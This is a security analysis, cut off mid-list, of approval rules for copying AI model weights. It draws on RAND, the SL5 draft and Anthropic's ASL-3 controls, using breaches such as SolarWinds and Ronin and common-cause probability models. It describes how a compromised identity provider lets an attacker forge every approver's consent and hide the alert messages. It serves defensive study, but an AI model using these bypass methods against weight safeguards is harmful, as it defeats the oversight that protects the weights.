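Anthropic's ASL-3 protections included more than 100 security controls for model weights, including "two-party authorization for model weight access", which Anthropic described as already established at other security-conscious organisations. The strength of this rule depends on what counts as "access". If it covered every time a researcher opened the weights, it would go further than RAND's SL3 rule, which requires several approvals only for copies. If it covered only copies, it would be weaker, since Anthropic did not mention executive approval.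 "Two-party" could also mean either a requester and one approver or a requester and two approvers.

Anthropic aimed the controls primarily at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It said it would continue to improve its mitigations against "more sophisticated insider threats" and its limits on outgoing data. A second approver can restrain an ordinary insider, but the announcement gives little reason to think the rule would stop an insider with accomplices or a state's backing.

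The limits on outgoing data got more attention than the two-party rule. Anthropic had begun restricting the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, so that its systems could block suspicious transfers. It called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits until it became very difficult to steal weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised our systems". Approvals may not give that assurance, because an attacker who has taken over the system that counts them can falsely report that everyone agreed. A limit on traffic can still hold if the attacker has not taken over the equipment that enforces it.

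The table compares the three rules on the six parts of a multi-party authorization rule.

| Part of the rule | RAND, SL3 rule on copies | Thiergart and colleagues, weight operations | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Each authorized copy of the full weights | Chosen by the company, with emphasis on models and their keys | "Model weight access" |
| Requester | May or may not count | May or may not count | May or may not count |
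| Approvers | Include a key executive | Include at least one custodian | Not specified |
| Quorum | "Multiple people" | Two | Two parties |
| Enforcement point | Not specified | Approval software or a split secret | Not specified |
| Expiry | After a fixed number of copies | Not specified | Not specified |

A company's internal rules may well contain good answers to the open points, and publishing all of those answers would help attackers. For example, naming the approvers would give an attacker a list of people to bribe. But a company could state whether the requester counts as an approver, or how long an approval lasts, without helping attackers much.

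### Stated and checked

Anthropic's announcement is the company's own account of its controls, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the two-party rule has exceptions. The NSA's two-man rule is a reason for caution, because it took inspectors with access to the sites to find that the rule was still incomplete.

RAND's SL2 security level requires an accredited third party to review the system and try to break into it before the company considers it secure. At SL3, an elite outside team gets substantial funding, access to the design and the code, and employee credentials so that it can test what an insider could do. Such a team could discover whether someone can still copy the weights without a second approval, for example by using an older tool. The result would convince outsiders only if somebody published it or showed it to a regulator.

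Thiergart and colleagues let a company's chief security officer or site manager certify its facilities. In an appendix, they ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The question is at least as pressing for the approval rules, because an inspector walking through a building can see a locked door but not a software option that bypasses approval.

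Security staff at AI companies have contributed to these proposals. RAND interviewed eight senior information security staff from frontier AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, but note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. The acknowledgments show that people in these companies know the proposals well, but not that any of the companies has adopted an approval rule from them.

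### How the approvers prove who they are

All of these rules rely on the enforcement point to distinguish one approver from another. RAND's SL1 helps by forbidding employees to share accounts and requiring multi-factor authentication for sensitive access, and SL2 adds the hardware keys. The levels are cumulative, so these measures also apply to the approvers at SL3 and above. But no RAND measure requires a company to verify each approver through a different system, and its requirement for independent security layers covers the defences around the weights, not the approvers.

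SL1 also includes single sign-on, which RAND recommends because fewer ways of logging in leave attackers fewer targets. This is sensible for most of a company's systems, but it conflicts with verifying approvers independently, because a separate login for some approvers would be one more system to maintain and defend. RAND does not discuss this conflict. A company could follow all of RAND's approval rules and give each approver a hardware key, yet still rely on a single identity provider to check all the keys.

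RAND comes closest to addressing the problem in its testing requirements. At SL3, the outside team must pay special attention to the interface to the weights "and its authentication system". A good team would probably check what happens to the approvals if an attacker controls the identity provider, but RAND doesn't require that check or specify what the result should be.

The SL5 draft's detailed rules on identity apply to machines. AI chips inside a Weight Enclave must prove their identity to one another with keys built into the hardware, without trusting the computers that host them. For people, the draft calls for multi-factor authentication at the doors of secure areas, but it has no equivalent rule for a custodian who approves an operation on the weights through software.

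Thiergart and colleagues apply the principle of independence to encryption between sites. Traffic between two sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data. The NIST text they reproduce for this requirement gives protection against "common mode failures" as a reason for diversity. The same reasoning would support verifying two approvers through separate systems, but the draft does not apply it to approvers.

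The omission may be temporary. Version 0.1 covers only part of what SL5 will need, and the complete version will build on the US Department of Defense's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, as the *SL5 Control Catalog* already does. Login rules do not take years to prepare, as buildings do, so there was little reason to include them in the first draft.

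## When all approvers log in through one identity provider

Suppose that a company requires three approvals from a pool of five people before anyone copies its model's weights. All five carry hardware security keys, requesters cannot approve their own requests, and each approval covers one copy. On paper this is a strict rule. But the approvers reach the approval software the way they reach everything else at work, by logging in through the company's identity provider. The argument against relying on such a rule goes as follows:

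1. The enforcement point recognises an approver only by the identity provider's assertion.
2. Whoever controls the identity provider can produce a valid assertion for any user.
3. One compromise of the identity provider therefore supplies every approval, and a larger quorum does not help.

The conclusion follows if the enforcement point relies only on assertions and the attacker can produce an assertion for any user. The first condition depends on the approval system, and the second depends on how far the attacker has compromised the identity provider.

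### What the enforcement point checks

In an ordinary approval tool, an approver follows a link, logs in through single sign-on, reads the request, and clicks a button. The tool then records an approval from an account on the roster. Its only evidence of who clicked is the identity provider's login assertion.

Requiring a fresh press of the security key for each approval may not stop an attacker who can forge the identity provider's assertions. The approval tool usually sends the browser back to the identity provider, which checks the press and issues a new assertion that the user has just authenticated. The tool never receives the key's signature, so the attacker can forge that assertion too. The extra press does stop an AI agent on the approver's laptop from approving in her name.

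Control of the identity provider is not enough to forge approvals if the enforcement point also requires something that the provider cannot produce. The enforcement point could hold each approver's public key and require a signature on the request itself, or it could require parts of a secret that only the approvers have. The SL5 draft standard accepts either approval software or a split secret, but the two are very different against an attacker who can forge logins, because a forged login does not contain the missing part of the secret.

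However, both methods can depend on the identity provider indirectly. If an approver keeps her part of the secret in a password manager that opens with single sign-on, an attacker with a forged login can get it. If she can replace a lost security key on a web page behind single sign-on, the attacker can register his own key there and sign as her from then on. Companies need a procedure for replacing lost keys, and they can easily build it on the company login without noticing that this makes the approvals depend on the identity provider.

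Some tools also accept approvals only from a company laptop or the office network. This makes a remote attack harder, unless the same login also controls the laptops. In a March 2026 alert about Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing an organisation's devices, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) advised organisations to use Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, to block unauthorized use of Intune's powerful functions. The advice is sensible, but in a company that follows it, someone who controls the administrators' Entra accounts can probably change the rules for laptops too.

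### Four degrees of control

Phishing-resistant hardware keys protect against fake login pages, one of the most common ways to take over an account. The key's signature covers the address of the site that requested it, so the real site rejects a signature collected by a fake one. The keys don't stop an attacker who bypasses the login step or who can change what the identity provider accepts.

| What the attacker has | Whose approvals the attacker can give | Does a hardware key at login prevent it? |
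|---|---|---|
| A stolen session | One approver's, until the session ends | No, but a fresh press for each approval mostly does |
| The power to reset or enrol credentials | Those of every user whose account that administrator manages | No, because the attacker enrols a different key |
| The signing key | Any user's, at every system that accepts the key | No, because nobody logs in |
| A flaw at the vendor | Depends on the flaw; at worst, any user's at any customer | Depends on the flaw; in the Entra ID case of 2025, no |

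### A stolen session

After a login, the browser holds a token, data that it sends with each later request so the user doesn't have to log in again. Many tokens work for whoever presents them. In 2021 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network by replaying an engineer's token, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had compromised the engineer's device, apparently before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured the token. The Board, a public-private panel that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents, assessed the group as affiliated with China.

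A hardware key does not prevent this, since the user has already pressed it. But each theft lets the thief act as only one approver, so a quorum of three still requires three thefts. Requiring a fresh press for each approval makes a single theft less useful, and RAND's SL2 rule of re-authenticating after about 60 seconds has a similar effect. Malicious software on the approver's laptop could still wait for her to press the key for another purpose and use that press.

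The Board also recommends tokens that work only for a particular request or network session, and it expects them to eliminate token theft and replay. A draft report by NIST and CISA, as summarised by the accounting firm KPMG, describes a related attack in which a thief takes a token meant for one system and uses it at another. The weight store can reject such a token by checking which system it is marked for.

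### An administrator who can enrol credentials

People lose their security keys, so an administrator has to be able to register new ones. An attacker who takes over the administrator's account can register a key on an approver's account and log in as her. The identity provider then checks the new key correctly and issues a technically genuine assertion. The approver's own key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to use it.

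An outsider may not need the administrator's account if they can persuade the help desk by phone to do the reset. Each successful call gives them one approver's account, whereas the administrator's account can give them all of the approvers' accounts in an afternoon. In a 2026 alert about account takeovers, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to use a separate channel to verify identity-related requests that arrive by phone or messaging.

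Companies can limit the damage by letting only a few administrators manage the approvers' accounts. Enrolling a new key should also leave a log entry, and the approver may get a message about a key she never registered.

Some administrators can change which signing keys other systems accept, as well as user accounts. Such an administrator is as dangerous as a thief who has copied the real key. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes intruders who gained enough privileges to create their own keys and, in some cases, their own fake sign-on system.

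### A stolen signing key

The 2020 SolarWinds intrusion, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, is the standard example of forged assertions. The intruders entered the networks of government agencies and companies, often through malicious code in Orion, a SolarWinds software product. In some networks they gained administrator rights and used them to obtain the key with which the victim's sign-on server signed its assertions. They could then forge assertions and, as CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (2021) explains, present them to cloud services without anyone checking them against the identity provider.

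Microsoft warned that such a thief could impersonate any of an organisation's existing users, including highly privileged ones. Multi-factor authentication did not help, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of a CISA warning, because the forged message replaces the login at which the user would have shown a second factor. The NSA did not regard this as a design flaw in federated login, which it said is only as secure as the components that authenticate users and sign the messages. The argument about approvers relies on the same point.

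In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to alert staff when an old key was still in use.

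The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a separate flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open business and government ones too. In the Board's words, the thieves had access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen.

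A stolen signing key lets an attacker impersonate only the users for whom the accepting systems trust that key. In 2023, a fault in the accepting software made that group far larger than Microsoft intended. Even without such a fault, a single company's approvers would normally all be in the group, because the same key signs their logins.

This also limits how well the Board's recommendations can protect a quorum. Giving each customer of a cloud provider a separate signing key limits a theft to one customer, but all the approvers belong to that customer. Replacing keys every month gives a thief less time, but copying the weights once may take only hours. A hardware security module would keep a thief from copying the key, but not from using it through the server.

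A more helpful recommendation is to keep a database of every token issued and reject any token that is not in it. A forger who has only the signing key would then fail. Google has reworked its identity system to rely on this check as much as possible. The Board notes, however, that the method does not work for third-party services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system. An AI company is in that position if its own weight store accepts logins from a cloud vendor. A company that runs both the identity system and the weight store can build the check.

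CISA's account of the SolarWinds intrusions named AD FS, the Microsoft software that companies run on their own servers for single sign-on. AD FS had another serious flaw in 2026. According to the online article *CVE-2026-56155* (2026), attackers were exploiting it to get at token-signing keys, and Microsoft released the first stage of a fix on 14 July. A key copied before the fix is installed keeps working even afterward, until the company replaces it.

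### A flaw at the vendor

A customer cannot prevent a fault inside a cloud identity provider, and may never learn of it. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a fault that the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found in July 2025 in Entra ID, where each customer organisation has a separate area called a tenant. With a token requested in his own test tenant, he could act as any user in any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators. Tenants in separate national clouds were probably the only exceptions. Microsoft's own services used such tokens to act on users' behalf, and an old interface for managing tenants did not properly check where a token came from.

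Customers' access policies did not apply to these tokens, so no setting would have protected a company. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days, and the public learned of it in September. Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse. Customers could not easily confirm this, because reading a tenant's data this way left no trace in the tenant's logs.

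The flaw was a little less direct a way to forge approvals than a stolen signing key, because the tokens gave access to the directory, where a company's accounts and settings are kept, and not to a weight store. An attacker would first have had to change something in the directory, such as creating an account or granting new permissions. Changes usually left log entries, but the entries would have named a real administrator as the person responsible. In effect, the flaw gave an attacker the power of an administrator who can enrol credentials, at almost every customer at once. An approver from an outside firm would have added no protection against this flaw if that firm also used Entra ID.

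All these cases concern email, directories and cloud accounts. It is a small inference that the same access would allow forged approvals, because an approval tool that uses single sign-on accepts the same kind of login message as a mailbox does.

### Raising the quorum

An attacker who has the identity provider's signing key can satisfy the 3-of-5 rule by forging assertions for three approvers, and perhaps a fourth for an engineer who will appear to have made the request. If the company changes the rule to 5-of-5, the attacker forges two more and still doesn't need to break into a second system or bribe anyone else. Barring requesters from approving their own requests doesn't help either, because the attacker can choose a requester who is not among the approvers.

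It makes little difference whether the attacker has the identity provider's signing key or can only enrol credentials, except that enrolment takes a few minutes per approver and leaves more traces. If the attacker instead steals login sessions, the effort rises with each approval required, as the people who wrote the rule presumably expected.

An attacker who can disable accounts at the identity provider can also lock out every approver, no matter how many there are, and so stop all legitimate copying of the weights.

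### Would the approvers notice?

A good approval tool notifies the people involved of each decision, so an approver who is told she approved a copy she never heard of will probably report it. In this respect, a forged approval is easier to catch than a forged mailbox login.

A larger quorum does help a little here. If each impersonated approver has a one in ten chance of noticing in time, and they notice independently, the company has a 27 percent chance of catching an attack that forges three approvals and a 41 percent chance of catching one that forges five. These numbers are only illustrative, and an attacker can lower the chance of being caught by choosing whom to impersonate. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker can pick three approvers who are asleep or on holiday, but a 5-of-5 rule requires impersonating all five.

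The 2023 intrusion is discouraging on this point. Storm-0558 read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department's security team was the first to detect it, on 15 June, with the help of an alert rule the team had written itself. The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The activity it flagged could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway. Some victims missed or ignored the warnings they later received, and others took them for spam or phishing.

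Approval notices also tend to go out by email or chat, which employees open with the same single sign-on. An attacker who can log in as an approver can read her messages and may be able to delete the one that would alert her. A reliable notice has to reach her through something the identity provider doesn't control, such as a call or message to a personal phone.

An approver who notices a problem needs time to act on it. If the copy starts as soon as the third approval arrives, the weights may already be stolen by the time the approver notices. RAND's SL4 delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the interface code is partly meant to stop an attacker with access to several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. RAND does not extend the delay to copies of the weights. Doing so would cause little disruption, because a company rarely has to open a data centre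 at a day's notice.

### One strong provider or several weak ones

RAND favours single sign-on because fewer ways of logging in leave fewer targets, which is also an argument against verifying approvers separately. In a joint report quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NSA-CISA report offers IAM guidance, addresses risks that threaten critical infrastructure*, the NSA and CISA also call single sign-on's capabilities "critical for security". A company that adds a second login system to avoid relying on one provider, then neglects it, could end up worse off.

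The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft checked tokens with various software libraries, which made it harder to check them correctly everywhere and to fix the fault in 2023. The board recommends that a provider use the same library for all its services.

Smaller and self-run systems have flaws too. NIST's *CVE-2026-25922* describes a flaw in authentik, an open-source identity provider, that let an attacker insert a malicious assertion under certain settings. The security firm Field Effect (2026) reported that in January 2026 the network-equipment maker Fortinet confirmed that attackers had logged in to fully updated devices through single sign-on. The flaw was in Fortinet's own implementation of the login standard. A cloud vendor can fix its service for all customers at once, as Microsoft did with Entra ID in three days, whereas each company that runs AD FS has to install its own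 updates.

On the other hand, customers have little way to tell whether their provider is well defended. The Board found that other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft published a probable explanation of the key theft in September 2023 and soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024. A provider with many customers is also worth more effort to an attacker. Researchers have followed Storm-0558 for more than 20 years, and industry links it to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA SecurID, a system of login codes with tens of millions of users.

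More importantly, the reply treats a second login system as an alternative to the first. If an approver may log in through either system, an attacker will choose the weaker one, and RAND's reasoning applies in full. But if the rule requires one approval through each system, the attacker has to defeat both, so even a mediocre second system makes the attack harder, as long as nobody can obtain both approvals through the first. Under a 2-of-3 rule with two approvers on the main provider, the second system adds no protection, because the attacker can get both approvals through the main provider.

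The second system still costs money, takes attention, and can block legitimate work if it fails. How much a company should invest in it may depend on the company's size. RAND advises organisations near SL1 and SL2 to use existing authentication products unmodified, since their own inventions are more likely to create flaws than to fix them. From SL3 upwards, it considers more proprietary work justified if that work builds on well-established products. RAND also first requires multi-party authorization at SL3. By RAND's standard, a company that is ready for approval rules should therefore be able to run a separate check for a handful of approvers, while everyone else keeps using single sign-on.

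### Which attackers the rule still stops

Requiring a second approval still works against a dishonest employee acting alone or an outsider with one hijacked account, and security agencies recommend it for that reason. On 11 March 2026, attackers remotely wiped devices belonging to Stryker, an American medical technology company. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reported that Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed the attack. A week later, CISA urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account for sensitive actions such as wiping devices, running scripts and changing administrators' permissions. It also recommended phishing-resistant authentication.

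The next day, McMurry (2026) criticised the advice in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, a post on a security company's blog. He called the second approval "a Speed Bump, Not a Wall" and argued that organisations that stopped there would remain open to the same attack, which he said had taken down 200,000 devices. This is a vendor's opinion, and it seems too dismissive if the attacker holds a single administrator's account. It is fairer if the attacker's account can create other administrators, because CISA's wording asks for approval from a second account, which the attacker could create and use to approve. Requiring a second approval for changes to administrators' permissions, as CISA also advises, closes part of that gap.

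An ordinary researcher who wants to steal the weights has to persuade colleagues to approve the copy. An employee who administers the identity provider may not have to persuade anyone, since one person with the power to enrol credentials can log in as three approvers in turn. This employee probably has no access to the weights, so RAND's cap of 20 people with the power to copy weights would not apply to them. RAND's extensive screening every six months is for employees with access to the weights or to sensitive systems. It would not cover this employee unless the company counts the identity provider as a sensitive system, which a company that relies on approvals should do.

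A tool that accepts only assertions gives almost no protection against an outsider who holds the signing key, so the company has to depend on measures that work regardless of who is logged in, such as limits on outgoing data. Russian and Chinese groups were behind the SolarWinds and Microsoft intrusions, but Mollema, working alone, found a way into almost every Entra ID tenant in the world while preparing two conference talks. A shared provider is therefore a problem at RAND's SL3, which is supposed to withstand criminal gangs and insiders, as well as at SL4 and above.

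## How much independence between approvers is worth

RAND asks for two "independent security layers" at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer qualifies if the security team believes it would hold "even if all other layers are completely undermined". Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails they treat the system's security as having failed, even if another layer would have stopped the attacker. RAND wants this redundancy because a capable attacker will sometimes have a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about.

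Suppose Alice and Bob are two approvers, and an attacker controls everything that confirms Alice's approvals, including her login, her laptop and the administrator's account that manages both. Bob is independent of Alice if the attacker still cannot approve as Bob. Two approvers with different names, laptops and security keys fail this test if the same identity provider authenticates both.

A test of whether two approvers are independent has to consider the compromise of each one. If Alice also administers the identity provider, an attacker with her account can enrol a new key for Bob and approve as him, but Bob's account does not let an attacker approve as Alice. A company that checked only the effects of compromising Bob's account would wrongly conclude that the two are independent.

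### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem. An aircraft may carry three copies of a critical part so that it can fly on any one of them. If each copy fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is one in a billion. A common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once, can make the true chance far higher. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) cites an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

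Common-cause failures have occurred in virtually every complex technology that relies on redundancy, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), deals with these failures by grouping the parts that one cause could disable. It cites an industry standard that names four kinds of link between parts: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance.

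Buying different equipment does not always break these links. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, the packing that seals pump shafts failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Similarly, a company's two identity providers could fail together if one person administers both.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It divides each part's chance of failure into a portion from causes that affect only that part and a portion, β, from causes that disable the whole group. According to the NRC, nuclear operators have mostly replaced it with models in which one cause can disable some of the group, but it is still useful when data are scarce. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model for safety systems because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. Data on captured approvers are scarcer than data on pump failures, so the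 simple model is a reasonable place to start.

### Five approvers and one provider

The numbers in this model are illustrative and do not estimate any company's risk.

Five approvers log in through one identity provider. In the course of one campaign, an attacker has a chance q = 0.05 of capturing each approver separately, for example by bribing her or stealing her session. The attacker also has a chance s = 0.02 of capturing the identity provider, which supplies all five approvals. If the rule requires m approvals, the attacker succeeds by capturing the provider or, failing that, at least m approvers:

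P = s + (1 − s) × P(at least m of 5 approvers captured)

If the separate captures are independent, the last term can be calculated by counting combinations. For m = 3, there are ten ways to choose three approvers out of five, each with probability 0.05³ × 0.95², so the probability of capturing exactly three is about 0.00113. The probability of capturing four or five adds 0.00003. The total is 0.00116, so P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116, or about 2.1 percent.

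| Approvals required (m) | Chance of theft from separate captures alone | Chance of theft with the shared provider included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

A second approval greatly reduces the risk in either column. A third cuts the chance of theft by separate captures to about a twentieth of its previous value, but only halves the chance when the provider is included. A fourth barely changes P, which can never fall below s. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the provider accounts for about 95 percent of the remaining risk. Halving s to 0.01 would lower the total risk to 1.1 percent, which no number of extra approvals can do.

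Each approver has a 6.9 percent total chance of being usable by the attacker. The shared 2 percentage points are 29 percent of that total, so β in the beta-factor model is 0.29.

The result depends on s being larger than the chance of capturing enough approvers separately. If s were one in 10,000, the 3-of-5 rule would leave a risk of 0.13 percent, nearly all of it from separate captures, and a fourth approver would be worth having. This is the strongest argument for putting everyone behind one very well defended provider. It assumes that the provider is much harder to capture than three of the company's employees, which the intrusions at Microsoft give reason to doubt.

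### Six approvers and two providers

If the company instead requires four approvals from six people and uses one provider, the attacker's chance is 2.01 percent, and almost all of it comes from the provider.

Suppose instead that the six are divided into two groups of three, each group has its own provider, and access requires two approvals from each group. The attacker can obtain a group's two approvals by capturing its provider or at least two of its members. The chance of capturing at least two members is 0.00725, so the chance for the group is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 0.0271. The attacker needs both groups, and 0.0271 squared is about 0.00073, or 0.07 percent. The risk is 27 times smaller with the same number of approvals.

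If any four of the six could approve access, an attacker who captured one provider would have three approvals and need only one more from the other group. The chance of theft would then be 0.6 percent, about eight times as high as when two approvals are required from each group.

Whatever the groups still share can undo most of the gain. If the attacker has a 1 percent chance of capturing a shared component that yields all six approvals, such as a tool that manages every approver's laptop, the total risk goes back up to 1.07 percent. The second provider then reduces the company's risk by only about half.

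Splitting the approvers into groups also makes the quorum harder to reach. If each person is reachable 80 percent of the time, at least four of the six are available for 90 percent of requests, but at least two in each group are available for only 80 percent. The remaining requests would have to wait. Adding a fourth person to each group raises the 80 percent to 95 percent but slightly weakens security.

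| Rule | Chance of theft | Quorum reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 6, one provider | 2.01% | 90.1% |
| Any 4 of 6, three people on each of two providers | 0.61% | 90.1% |
| 2 of 3 from each group, separate providers | 0.07% | 80.3% |
| 2 of 3 from each group, separate providers, one shared component at 1% | 1.07% | 80.3% |
| 2 of 4 from each group, separate providers | 0.11% | 94.6% |

The availability figures assume that approvers are away at unrelated times, but public holidays and company retreats take people away at the same time. A common cause can therefore delay legitimate work as well as let a thief gain access.

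The chance that the attacker captures both providers is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, which is more than half of the 0.07 percent total. This calculation assumes that capturing one provider does not make the other easier to capture, which is doubtful when the same attacker is trying both. If capturing one provider raised the chance of capturing the other from 2 percent to 10 percent, the total would roughly triple, to 0.23 percent. At 50 percent, it would be 1.0 percent.

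Nuclear engineers have some data on a comparable question, how often a cause that disables equipment in one reactor also disables similar equipment in the reactor next door. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found, in a preliminary count, that only about 10 percent involved similar parts in different reactor units. Until better figures exist, analysts following its handbook multiply the usual shared-failure parameters by 0.1 for parts in different units. Separation evidently made shared failures less common but didn't eliminate them. The 10 percent figure doesn't transfer to identity providers because, unlike pumps, they face adversaries looking for what they have in common.

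### Mistakes that separate people share

In the model, the captures are independent of one another. Engineers who built redundant software made a similar assumption, and Knight and Leveson tested it.

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The method can be very reliable if versions written separately also fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and asked each to write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and they accepted a program only if it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

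This produced 27 programs, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million more tests, comparing the results with a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

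Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

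Redundancy still helped in the experiment. The counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13, a reduction by a factor of about 54. If the failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on about 0.4 tests in a million, a reduction by a factor of nearly 2,000. A second approver may likewise be well worth having but reduce failures much less than multiplying the individual failure rates suggests.

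Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend beyond the program they had tested, which was short (between 327 and 1,004 lines). Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom. A company protecting model weights has the same problem, because it cannot wait for enough thefts to learn whether its approvers fail independently.

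The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Versions written by a single language model presumably have more in common than versions written by 27 students. A company that wanted two separately written programs to count its approvals would have to consider this similarity.

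One of Knight and Leveson's explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Similarly, some attackers are better at capturing any approver. Suppose that nine attackers in ten cannot capture any approver, while the tenth captures each one with probability 0.5. The average chance per approver is still 5 percent, as in the model, and the approvers share no component. But the chance of capturing at least three out of five is now 5 percent, about 43 times the 0.12 percent that independent captures would give. Requiring a fourth approval would lower it to 1.9 percent. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, since RAND's experts thought state operations were much more likely than criminal gangs to succeed in planting a new employee.

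### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a digital currency tied to the US dollar) from the bridge of the Ronin network, a blockchain that served the online game *Axie Infinity*. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put the loss at $625 million. A bridge holds assets from one blockchain while their owners use them on another. Withdrawals from Ronin's bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, computers that each held a private key. This 5-of-9 quorum of cryptographic signatures was a stronger design than approval buttons behind a company login.

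But the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's own account of the theft, attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee through a targeted phishing message, moved from there into the company's IT systems, and gained control of the four validators, which left them one signature short.

The Axie DAO, a decentralised organisation associated with the game, ran its own validator (Fortune, 2022). In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with a heavy load of users. The DAO put Sky Mavis on a list that allowed it to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the attackers used it, through a Sky Mavis server, to get the fifth signature.

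The quorum required five signatures, but breaking into one company was enough to get them all. The DAO's validator belonged to a separate organisation and for most purposes would have counted as independent. It failed RAND's test because a temporary favour stayed in effect after it was no longer needed. A company could create the same link by letting an approver delegate her approvals to a colleague during a holiday and forgetting to end the delegation. RAND's SL3 rule that permissions expire unless renewed is a good remedy, if the company applies it to delegated approvals.

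Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) gave two explanations for the breach. On 30 March, Sky Mavis wrote that the evidence pointed to social engineering (deceiving people) "rather than a technical flaw". The next day it named the small number of validators as the root cause. Phishing explains how the attackers got in, but not why one employee's account led to four keys. The company planned to expand from nine validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100, but having more validators helps only if other organisations run them. If Sky Mavis controlled 11 of the 21, the same break-in would give an attacker a majority.

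It responded immediately by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight. This would have stopped the theft, because the attackers had five signatures and would have needed three of the four remaining validators. The larger quorum helps here because some validators were out of the attackers' reach. It would not have helped in the earlier example, where all five approvers were behind one provider. In general, the quorum must exceed the number of approvals any single compromise can supply.

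Sky Mavis had not chosen the higher threshold before because some validators had fallen behind the rest of the network or got stuck, and with a threshold of five the bridge could work without them. With a threshold of eight, two absent validators are enough to stop every withdrawal.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and found out when a user reported that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The US government attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

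### What approvers usually share

The approvers in one company are likely to have all of these in common:

- The identity provider, which can vouch for every one of them.
- Managed laptops. An attacker who controls the tool that manages them can infect every approver's laptop at once. If all approvals happen on these laptops, a second identity provider does not help.
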